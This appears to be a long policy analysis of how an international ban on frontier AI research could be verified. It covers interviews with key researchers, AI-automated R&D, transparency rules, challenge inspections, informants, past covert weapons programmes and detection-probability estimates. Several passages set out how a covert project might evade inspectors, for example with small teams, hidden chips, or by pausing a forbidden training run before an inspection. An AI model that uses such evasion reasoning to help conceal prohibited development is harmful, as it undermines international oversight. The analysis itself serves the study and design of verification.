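The closest thing to a trial of a treaty audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Although Anthropic had invited METR in, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained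 quite unsure which was right. Treaty auditors would have the simpler task of finding out whether a team was doing banned work at all, but the company might try to mislead them.

Foreign auditors who understand the research could also take ideas home. In the online discussion of Plan A, one commenter proposed keeping Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories at all times, and vice versa. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could each run it secretly.

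American and Chinese officials would also interview people who had done restricted research or who worked in related fields. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent, since inspectors may question a site's operators. The researcher's own government could send an observer to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but few people would accuse their government of running a secret project in front of one of its officials.

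How practical all this is depends on how many people inspectors have to follow. Scher and colleagues give several estimates.

| Group | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common belief; one laboratory head said fewer than 150 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 2,708 names in reports on six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
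| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of major chip companies | 1 million | Published staff numbers |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI websites and online courses |

The smallest number matters most and has the least evidence behind it. The laboratory head who gave it, David Luan of Amazon, was estimating how many people he would trust with a huge budget to develop a frontier model. A government with no better choice might trust many more.

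A MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 people stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate, but calls such figures uncertain gut estimates. Suppose algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple each year. At a third of that rate, it would improve about 1.4-fold a year, and a thousandfold improvement would take 19 years instead of a little over six. If efficiency would otherwise grow tenfold each year, the same improvement would take nine years instead of three. Even if the guess is right, stopping the best people would only delay the problem.

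Interviews are more useful if inspectors can choose people from a short list of the most important researchers. Suppose a covert project employs 20 of the 500 people on such a list. If inspectors interviewed 50 of the 500 at random, they would have about an 88% chance of meeting at least one member of the project. If they chose 50 at random from all 5,000 technical staff, the chance would be about 18%. Some members would lie successfully. If only one in five interviews with members exposed the project, the chance of finding it would be about a third with the short list and 4% with the long one.

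Small teams are even harder to detect. If a team had three members on the short list instead of 20, inspectors would have only a 27% chance of meeting any of them. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large effort with many researchers and AI chips, but they acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative type of AI.

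Inspectors could also look for career changes, such as several experts on the same subject leaving their jobs without an obvious new employer. MIRI's current draft calls for monitoring researchers' employment. Article IX of the earlier *If Anyone Builds It* draft called for monitoring their "whereabouts" as well.

A ban would put many of these people out of work, which would make them easier to recruit. One reader of MIRI's proposal asked what would stop a drug cartel from hiring them. A MIRI researcher replied that few people have the skills and that the law and social pressure would discourage them from defecting. Paying them to do other work might work better. In 1994, several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI researchers.

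### When AI does the research

Monitoring a few hundred people works only while AI research depends on them. The MIRI researcher who guessed at the effect of removing the top 500 assumed that humans still drove AI research, and warned that verification would become harder if AI systems took over the research.

METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, but considers that number very uncertain. On the central estimates, models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

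Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI's fully independent contributions would soon matter more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents could finish 23% alone in March and 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves finished models.

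AI systems are weaker at deciding what to investigate. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. For now, a covert project probably needs some experienced researchers to choose its direction.

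A covert project may need far fewer researchers if they use coding agents. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. Taken literally, that means 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them. A smaller team has fewer people who might resign, boast or talk to an inspector.

Heavy use of AI also creates evidence, so inspectors could detect some automated research by monitoring chips instead of people. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If 50 covert researchers worked like the heavy users, they would use more than $1 million worth a day. They would need either a large cluster of their own or an account with a company that could see what they were doing.

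Scher and colleagues note that AI companies already monitor customers for signs that someone is developing biological weapons, and companies could look for restricted research in the same way. They are unsure how comprehensive such monitoring is. It would be of limited use against a government, because a covert project could run an open or stolen model on hidden chips. Small requests about debugging or statistics would also look much like ordinary programming.

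Having few hidden chips might also limit what a developer could achieve with automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computing power to use them. In that case, a large improvement in algorithms would achieve little until the developer had more chips for training. Reality may not match this case closely, but the possibility gives inspectors another reason to keep the hidden stock small, even if they can't stop every new idea.

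A rule based on how much of the research AI does would also be hard to write. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a friendly reviewer with access to private data can't be more certain than that, rival governments would probably disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed.

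### Secrecy and openness

Publishing AI research lets outsiders check whether it is safe, but it also gives a covert project ideas it can use. In the online discussion of Plan A, one critic argued that nearly all progress in AI has come from researchers sharing their discoveries, citing the transformer paper, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. A co-author of the plan replied that penalties would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter rules if governments supported them and found ways to limit the harm.

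*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) supports part of the critic's argument. If leading companies keep their innovations secret, smaller developers could improve much more slowly. But according to the paper, they would probably catch up eventually as long as the field shares some progress.

Another Plan A author has estimated how much would leak to covert projects under three sets of rules. "Weights" here means progress from using more computing power in training.

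| Rules | What outsiders could see | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all training code and algorithms | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | Edited reports from isolated auditors and researchers | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | Occasional yes-or-no signals | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

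The author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from computing. Under full transparency, the total is therefore ½ × 67% + ½ × 10%, or about 38%. The author's table labels the algorithm figures as the share defended, but the totals are correct only if they are the share that leaks. All these numbers are the author's estimates, and nobody has tested any of the three systems.

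Plan A recommends total research transparency. It argues that many independent experts would judge safety better than a small, isolated group of officials, and that countries could check one another's regulations. Companies would also have less reason to search for better algorithms, because competitors could copy them at once. They would have less reason to do safety research too, so the plan would subsidise it. Plan A accepts that covert projects would get the published algorithms, but considers the risk very low if progress were slow enough and the authorities could find all but the smallest projects.

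The argument for transparency is weaker under a ban with one permitted project, because that project would have no competitors to discourage and its member governments could send their own experts to examine it. On these estimates, filtered transparency would leak about a third less than full transparency, but the public and non-member countries would have to rely on a few insiders to tell them whether the project was safe.

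METR had the same problem when it studied Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could have given others "a roadmap". He also said that the information was commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous and how much was only valuable to competitors, and they would have the same doubt about a government that classified its research.

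### Free speech, surveillance and academic freedom

A ban on publishing or teaching research would face legal challenges in countries that protect free speech. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this part of the law is constitutional.

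AI research would be harder to restrict than bomb design, because far more people study AI and most of their work is useful. Until 1996, the United States restricted exports of cryptography under rules meant for weapons, which held back private companies that wanted to develop and use it. Researchers might also avoid permitted topics close to the banned ones for fear of prosecution. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions should be as narrow as possible and that the international office could tell people in advance what was allowed.

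They also point out that scientists have accepted limits before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and ruled out some of the most dangerous ones. But the biologists wrote the guidelines themselves and could go on teaching the subject. The rules in MIRI's draft would be compulsory, and MIRI suggests in a footnote that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

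A different objection to monitoring researchers is that most of them would have done nothing wrong. A government could use its list of experts to harass critics or to stop them from emigrating. Plan A rejects surveillance of researchers altogether. MIRI dropped "whereabouts" from its draft, which makes the monitoring less intrusive, but knowing who employs a researcher is less useful if the employer is a front.

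Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and they propose joint international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. How convincing this is depends largely on whether one expects superintelligence soon, since people who doubt that it is coming would be giving up freedoms to prevent something they consider unlikely.

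Authorities would find it especially difficult to be transparent about how they define restricted research. Researchers can't obey a rule they aren't allowed to read, and courts would be reluctant to punish them for breaking it. But a precise public list of forbidden techniques would show a covert project which ideas the authorities considered most promising.

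## Inspections, informants and intelligence services

Whether a violation is a forbidden training run in a declared data centre, a warehouse of smuggled chips or three theorists with a laptop, some people know about it. An informant or an intercepted phone call could expose any of these violations, whereas chip counts and satellite images help with only some. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. Whistleblowers have the highest priority among the eight, followed by intelligence gathering, interviews and search warrants.

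*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as feasible within a year. The table compares what each source needs and how a host government could obstruct it.

| Source | Who runs it | Access it needs | How a host could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections | International inspectors | Regular entry to declared sites | Do the forbidden work elsewhere |
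| Challenge inspections | International inspectors, at another state's request | Entry to any suspected site within about a day | Refuse, delay or clear up first |
| Whistleblowers | Inspectors or a foreign government | A private way for staff to make contact | Watch staff, threaten relatives, tell few people |
| Defectors | Foreign governments | A route out of the country | Restrict travel, keep families at home |
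| Interviews | International inspectors | The right staff, preferably abroad | Coach them or send substitutes |
| Intercepted communications | National intelligence services | No permission from the host | Encrypt messages or avoid sending them |
| Financial and customs records | Banks, customs officers, intelligence services | Records, often held in other countries | Buy through front companies |

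### Inspections on schedule and on suspicion

Routine inspections check what a government has declared, and they force a cheating government to lie in detail. For example, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, explains that if Russia reports how many missiles it has at each base, a visit to one base can prove the report false, but a single national total would be much harder to disprove. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, aims for a 90% chance of detecting any diversion of the most sensitive materials from declared facilities. Its verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

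Finding undeclared sites takes a different power, the challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice because another party suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest version. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. *Three Types of Inspections*, a fact sheet from the OPCW, which enforces the convention, distinguishes these visits from routine inspections and from investigations of alleged chemical attacks.

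MIRI's draft treaty borrows the idea of challenge inspections. If its Executive Council ordered one, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, other countries could watch the site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

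The quota seems workable if analysts first narrow the list of suspected sites. In the earlier illustration of a search through 2,000 candidate sites, one sensor left about 100 suspected sites, five times the quota, while two independent tests left six or seven.

The voting rule is a bigger problem because MIRI's draft agreement requires consensus on the Executive Council, so an accused country with a seat could block the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. A ban on AGI would probably need a similar rule. Otherwise, the two countries most able to run a large covert project could block inspections of their own facilities.

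Scher notes that no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) discusses why the United States fired missiles at Syria over its chemical weapons without first requesting one. Governments may hold back because a request could reveal what their spies know, the accused country could demand an inspection in return, or a visit that finds nothing could make the next accusation harder to believe. Without a precedent, nobody knows how a powerful country would behave if inspectors arrived at a site and it had 24 hours to let them in.

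The IAEA can make similar visits, but only in countries that have signed an extra agreement called an Additional Protocol. More than half of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members without nuclear weapons have done so. Scher also suggests search warrants for files and computers, since researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve each warrant. This should reduce the risk of a foreign government using warrants to harass a rival's companies, though the host could stall by rejecting every candidate for judge.

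### Paying and protecting informants

The usual model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) scheme, which pays them 10–30% of the resulting penalties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 case in which three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million and the informants received $83 million. Since 2010, the scheme has paid out more than $2 billion.

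A secret government project would not produce a fine to share with informants, so member states would have to fund the rewards themselves. MIRI's draft leaves the question of rewards open, because other governments might see them as paying their citizens to betray them. It does provide for asylum, travel documents and safe passage for informants and their families. Secrecy agreements could not lawfully stop anyone from reporting a violation, and punishing an informant would break the treaty. The asylum provision has precedents in US law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists.

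Promises like these matter only if the informant can get a message out. Baker and colleagues warn that encrypted email is little use to someone whose computer the government controls or whose screen is on camera. They suggest that the host regularly send staff to a building the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked to the inspectors.

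During these visits, the inspectors could show employees what their employer had declared. A researcher might notice, for example, that a cluster declared idle in March had actually been busy. The researcher would read the declaration on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from the host's representative so that the employer could not watch for a reaction, and from the inspectors' representative so that the inspectors could not steal secrets.

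The host could send substitutes instead of the real employees. Inspectors could check names against publications and social media, and check whether each person had the knowledge the job required. The substitutes might also report the deception. The inspections would work best at AI companies, since some suppliers have too many employees to send them all. TSMC and Amazon's cloud division, for example, each have around 100,000.

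A large AI project involves many people who could report it. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many electricians, guards and suppliers who would also notice a secret data centre. But a government could choose a smaller group, vet its members for loyalty and tell each of them little about the project.

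Loyalty could also work in the treaty's favour. Scher proposes that national leaders publicly declare secret AGI work a serious offence even when a superior orders it. In 1973, the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. A similar order would give a nervous engineer some protection, and issuing it would be risky for a leader planning to cheat. Some participants may also be afraid of what they are building, a motive for reporting that people selling dubious securities seldom had.

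Rewards will attract false accusations too. Baker and colleagues would pay only after somebody had independently confirmed the claim.

### Interviews, intercepts and payments

Inspectors can also question people who have not come forward, and a group hiding a project has to keep its story consistent across many separate conversations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety, which would partly solve the problem of government observers sitting in.

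Researchers disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors. Scher wants governments to sponsor the research and use the resulting detectors on key researchers and officials. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but even a weak signal could help inspectors decide where to look next. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing reliable lie detectors because governments could abuse them. The AI Futures Project's confidence that no covert project would survive to 2040 depends partly on this technology.

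Intelligence services can work without the host country's cooperation. Arms control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, intercepts and sensors. The first nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on these alone for verification. Later treaties also banned interference, such as jamming satellites or hanging nets over mobile missiles. MIRI's draft would also prohibit interference and deliberate concealment. Under it, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, with full access to the inspectors' data.

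Harack and colleagues think remote observation can show the broad pattern of a rival's investment in chips and power, but not reliably what the chips are doing. Spies, hackers or financial investigators might find that out. Wasil and colleagues describe a bank's report of suspicious activity that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. A bank might similarly report a small company that has no customers but rents thousands of chips or pays researchers' salaries.

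An intelligence agency may have trouble convincing others of what it has found. It may be unwilling to reveal its source, and a document it hands over might be a forgery. No nuclear treaty obliges intelligence agencies to share what they know, and in practice they share it inconsistently. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. That seems reasonable as long as the two remain rivals, but it would be less reassuring if they ran the international project together and a smaller member suspected them both.

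### Five covert weapons programmes

Past weapons programmes give some idea of which sources work. The start dates for work at the Syrian and Iranian sites are approximate.

| Programme | Work began | Outsiders learned | What revealed it | What inspectors had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | A defector, then inspections after a war | Secret plants, and plutonium made at a reactor they visited |
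| Soviet Biopreparat | 1974 | 1989 | A defector | There were no inspectors |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence | The whole site |
| Iran's Natanz plant | 2000 | 2002 | An exile group, perhaps after intelligence services | The site, and centrifuge research since 1985 |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 | By 2009 | Western intelligence services | The whole site |

Iraq is the most embarrassing case for inspectors. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, but it checked only declared material. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the hidden programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, cost perhaps $5–10 billion, and was 18 to 30 months away from producing enough material for a bomb. Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* explains that most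 experts expected Iraq to enrich uranium in centrifuges. Iraq was also using electromagnets, an older method, and exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement* reports that its purchases for this method stayed secret. Iraq had also made a tiny amount of plutonium in the reactor at Tuwaitha while the reactor was under inspection.

Iraq's cooperation on declared material was little evidence that it had declared everything. IAEA (1992) reports that "the initial omens looked good" on the first visit after the war, when Iraqi staff showed inspectors where they had buried enriched uranium to protect it from bombing. Inspectors needed a defector's information and much more intrusive inspections to uncover what Iraq had not declared.

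Inspectors confirmed the defector's account of pilot work at Tuwaitha and a planned production site at Tarmiya, according to a magazine article reproduced by acamedia.info. But he, or at least the people using his information, also got things wrong. A leaked intelligence estimate that Iraq had already made 12 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium was, in one US official's words, a "severe worst-case scenario". A decade later, an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which the United States used to help justify the 2003 invasion.

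Biopreparat was a supposedly civilian network of Soviet laboratories and factories that developed biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty had no inspections. An anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people in 1979, and Moscow blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove much until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By then Biopreparat had been running for about 15 years.

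Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a Syrian reactor building in 2007, and Israel bombed the building that September. The United States did not brief the IAEA until the following April. Syria then gave explanations that conflicted with its own paperwork. According to Baker's 2023 paper, Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents described it as material for filtering acid. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after the building was destroyed.

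An Iranian exile group publicly identified Natanz in August 2002, though American intelligence may already have known about it. The reporting rule that Iran then recognised required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz in secret was arguably legal. An AI treaty with a similar delay would let a country finish a data centre before anyone could ask about it. Western agencies had watched Fordow for some time before three governments announced its existence in September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about the site a few days earlier, probably because it realised that the site had been discovered.

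Informants and intelligence services, not routine inspections, exposed all five programmes. This is a strong argument for giving informants and intelligence agencies a formal role. Inspectors are still useful because they confirmed much of what the informants said and kept some of these governments from using declared sites. After the discovery of Iraq's programme, governments also created the Additional Protocol so that inspectors could look for undeclared sites.

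The list contains only programmes that somebody found. If five more had stayed hidden, the true detection rate would be 50% instead of 100%, but the table would look the same. Iraq came close to being one of the missing cases, because the full inspections followed its defeat in a war over Kuwait. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, the enrichment programme was expected to produce large amounts of bomb material by the mid-1990s. The sources are also biased, because histories record the scientists who defected but not those who considered defecting and stayed.

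### How AI differs from these cases

Nuclear work leaves particles behind. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had demolished the remains of its reactor and put up a new building, but the inspectors' samples still contained processed uranium that Syria had not declared. AI chips leave no such residue, so inspectors of an emptied room could not tell whether it had held AI chips or other computers. The operator can also erase or replace the storage drives.

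How quickly an owner can remove or hide evidence affects what a challenge inspection can prove. An owner with 100,000 H100s in eight-chip servers would have to remove 12,500 servers to empty the site within 24 hours, or almost nine a minute, while other countries watched the gates. Inspectors would almost certainly find the chips, but the owner could stop a forbidden training run and start a permitted job in minutes. An owner with only 16 chips, in two servers, could load everything into a van, and the officials searching vehicles would have to know that the servers mattered.

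AI chips are also ordinary products that thousands of businesses own, whereas few businesses have a reason to own a uranium centrifuge. Scher thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few of them. Analysts missed Iraq's electromagnets partly because they were looking for a different technology, and they could likewise miss a covert project that used older chips or an unfamiliar approach to AI.

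Time is probably the most important difference. Outsiders discovered Natanz fastest of the five programmes, after about two years. In that time, a cluster of 100 H100e could reach about six times MIRI's ceiling for new models. Slow discovery was often good enough with nuclear weapons because the plants took so long to build. Syria's reactor had never run when Israel bombed it, and Natanz and Fordow had not begun production when they were discovered.

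A finished AI model is harder to eliminate than a reactor because it is easy to copy. Israel eliminated a Syrian reactor by destroying a building, but even if an informant leads inspectors to the right data centre, the model's owner may already have sent the weights elsewhere.

Some differences make a covert AI project easier to detect. Nearly all its work is on computers, so a spy or hacker who gained access could copy the code, the experiment records and the names of everyone involved. Most of the world's best chips come from a few companies, where any employee could be an informant.

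### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections would be needed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses these talks as a warning for AI. He argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from technical experts.

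A hypothetical example shows why science could not settle it. Suppose seismometers recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year, five of which were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 14% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 31% chance. Inspectors could improve those odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and better instruments would leave fewer ambiguous ones. But the calculation can't determine whether a 14% chance is enough to deter cheating, or whether stopping the other side's tests is worth the remaining risk.

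The governments never agreed on a number of inspections, though they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They left underground tests out of the treaty. MIRI's quota of 20 challenge inspections could be disputed in the same way, because a negotiator who wanted no treaty could demand 40.

Genuine technical doubts can serve the same purpose. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban stressed how well this might work, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects similar arguments about training runs spread over many sites. He proposes that both sides agree in advance which forms of cheating to test, and that experts trusted by both publish the results with their uncertainties.

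Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight and calls this a political choice. The trend is also discouraging, as New START, which allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, 2026).

### More assurance exposes more secrets

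The Soviet Union had a reason to resist extra inspections even if it planned no secret tests, because any inspector might be a spy. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security that affects every monitored agreement. Sometimes the loss of security outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

Daley argues that with AI the two problems make each other worse. A government afraid of spying restricts what inspectors can see. Its rival is then less sure that the government is complying, and the rival's politicians demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI could speed up this cycle, because the same software that finds a forbidden training run in a set of records might also work out a laboratory's schedule or how often its chips fail. The inspected country would also have to worry about what future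 software could learn from records it hands over today.

He thinks data centres fall between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big cluster is as visible as a silo, but it may do commercial, scientific and military work in the same week. To check the size of a training run, an inspector might need to learn how the chips connect and how heavily the owner uses them. That would also reveal how much computing the country could mobilise in a crisis.

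Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate the information needed to verify the treaty from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Arms control has done this with simpler objects. Under American and Soviet missile treaties, teams of 30 monitors lived beside missile factories and, without going inside, measured anything leaving the gate that was big enough to hold a banned missile. A training run has no physical measurement comparable to a missile's length, and Daley concedes that nobody has shown that filterability works for AI computing against a state.

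His example is also an easier case than a ban on AGI. He imagines the United States and China continuing to develop AI but declaring their large training runs, so that neither gets a nasty surprise. Even then, he doubts that a country confident of a lasting lead would want to take part. A ban would require each government to stop its own work and trust that the others had stopped too, so governments would need more assurance, which would require more access. Member states would have fewer frontier laboratories of their own to protect, which would help a little, but they would still have military data centres to protect.

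The vicious circle is plausible but not inevitable, since governments have sometimes accepted foreign inspectors at sensitive sites under the missile treaties. Daley does not try to measure how strong the effect would be with AI, but his argument is a reason for inspectors not to collect extra data just because they can.

Researchers from both countries have started to work out how verification could be done in practice. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 24 November, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen. Its 12 authors include Chinese and Western specialists. The paper discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims about one country that the other could check, and groups the methods into oversight, mathematical or other proof, and infrastructure. It treats these as complementary, which fits the lesson from Iraq that no single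 source is enough.

The paper is much more cautious than MIRI's draft. It looks for arrangements both governments might accept, and says finding them will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. It also considers how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. Daley also wants joint testing, and cites the scientists who spent two decades working out how to detect nuclear tests before governments signed a comprehensive ban in 1996. He thinks a similar effort for AI would have to work in short cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises, because methods that took 20 years to agree on would be out of date before anyone could use them.

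## Estimating the chance of catching a covert project in time

Western intelligence services took up to three years to discover Iran's Fordow plant, and that was soon enough because the plant had not started production. Authorities enforcing a ban on AGI would likewise have to find a covert project before it succeeds. The detection time, which runs from the start of the violation until other parties have evidence good enough to act on, has to be shorter than the time the project needs. Finding a project in its eighth year would be soon enough if it needed ten years, but finding it in its third month would be too late if it needed only two months.

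A covert project's success is harder to define than a violation. A run of just over 10²⁴ FLOP would break MIRI's ceiling, but the resulting model might be no more capable than ones that anybody can already download. A project becomes truly dangerous when it has AI that can do most AI research by itself, or when it is so far ahead that it can ignore other countries' threats. Nobody knows how much computing either would take. A sensible estimate would start with how long hidden chips would need for training runs of a known size, and then consider what else the project has to do.

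### From hidden chips to training time

At 40% of its maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The length of a training run is therefore:

days = training FLOP ÷ (number of H100e × 3.4 × 10¹⁹)

A project with 10,000 H100e would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 500,000 would need about six days. The table gives illustrative results for other sizes.

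| Hidden H100e | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |
| 1.5 million | 5 hours | 2 days | 19 days |

The first and third rows are the two ends of the MIRI researcher's guess about how many chips would escape monitoring, and the last row is the AI Futures Project's median. Training today's leading models took roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. A covert project could repeat such a run in two months with the most chips in the researcher's range, but would need eight years with the fewest.

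These figures are closer to a minimum than a forecast, because a project does much more than one training run. Developers first test their methods in smaller experiments, and some large runs fail. If the final run used only a quarter of the project's computing, 290 days would become more than three years, and six days would become more than three weeks. Dividing the chips among several sites would also waste some of their capacity.

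The project also needs training data. It can collect text from the internet before the ban starts, but for reinforcement learning it needs large sets of problems whose answers a program can check, and people or other models have to produce them. Its staff also have to get the training software working on whatever mixture of chips the project could obtain. With hundreds of thousands of chips, this work could easily take longer than the training.

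Finally, the project has to run the finished model on chips that could otherwise be training the next one. One commenter on Plan A assumed that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the maximum speed of an H100. On that assumption, 500,000 hidden chips could run at most 500,000 artificial minds at human speed, and only if the software were as efficient as the brain. That would still be a far larger research staff than any AI company has.

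### Combining the sources of evidence

Suppose that chip records, satellites, informants, intercepted messages and financial records each have a 30% chance of exposing a covert project within a year. All the probabilities here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the five sources are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the authorities have an 83% chance of finding the project that year. If the sources are fully dependent, they all succeed or fail together, and the chance is only 30%.

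A project's length matters at least as much. If the authorities find projects at a steady rate of *r* a year, their chance of finding one that lasts *T* years is 1 − e^(−rT). At a rate of 0.5 a year, they would catch a six-month project 22% of the time and a three-year project 78% of the time.

A rate of 0.5 discoveries per year of secret work would be good by historical standards. Outsiders took about 36 years in total to learn of the five secret weapons programmes in Iraq, the Soviet Union, Syria and Iran, or about 0.14 discoveries per year. Counting programmes that nobody found would lower that rate, but an AI treaty would involve a much more thorough search.

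In the next table, a rate of 0.36 corresponds to the five fully dependent sources and a rate of 1.8 to the five independent ones.

| Length of project | 0.14 a year | 0.36 a year | 0.5 a year | 1.8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| Six months | 7% | 16% | 22% | 59% |
| Three years | 34% | 66% | 78% | Over 99% |
| Ten years | 75% | 97% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Even the best of these systems would probably miss a project that took one month, and any of them would probably detect one that took ten years. Disagreement about whether a ban is enforceable is therefore largely disagreement about how long a covert project would take.

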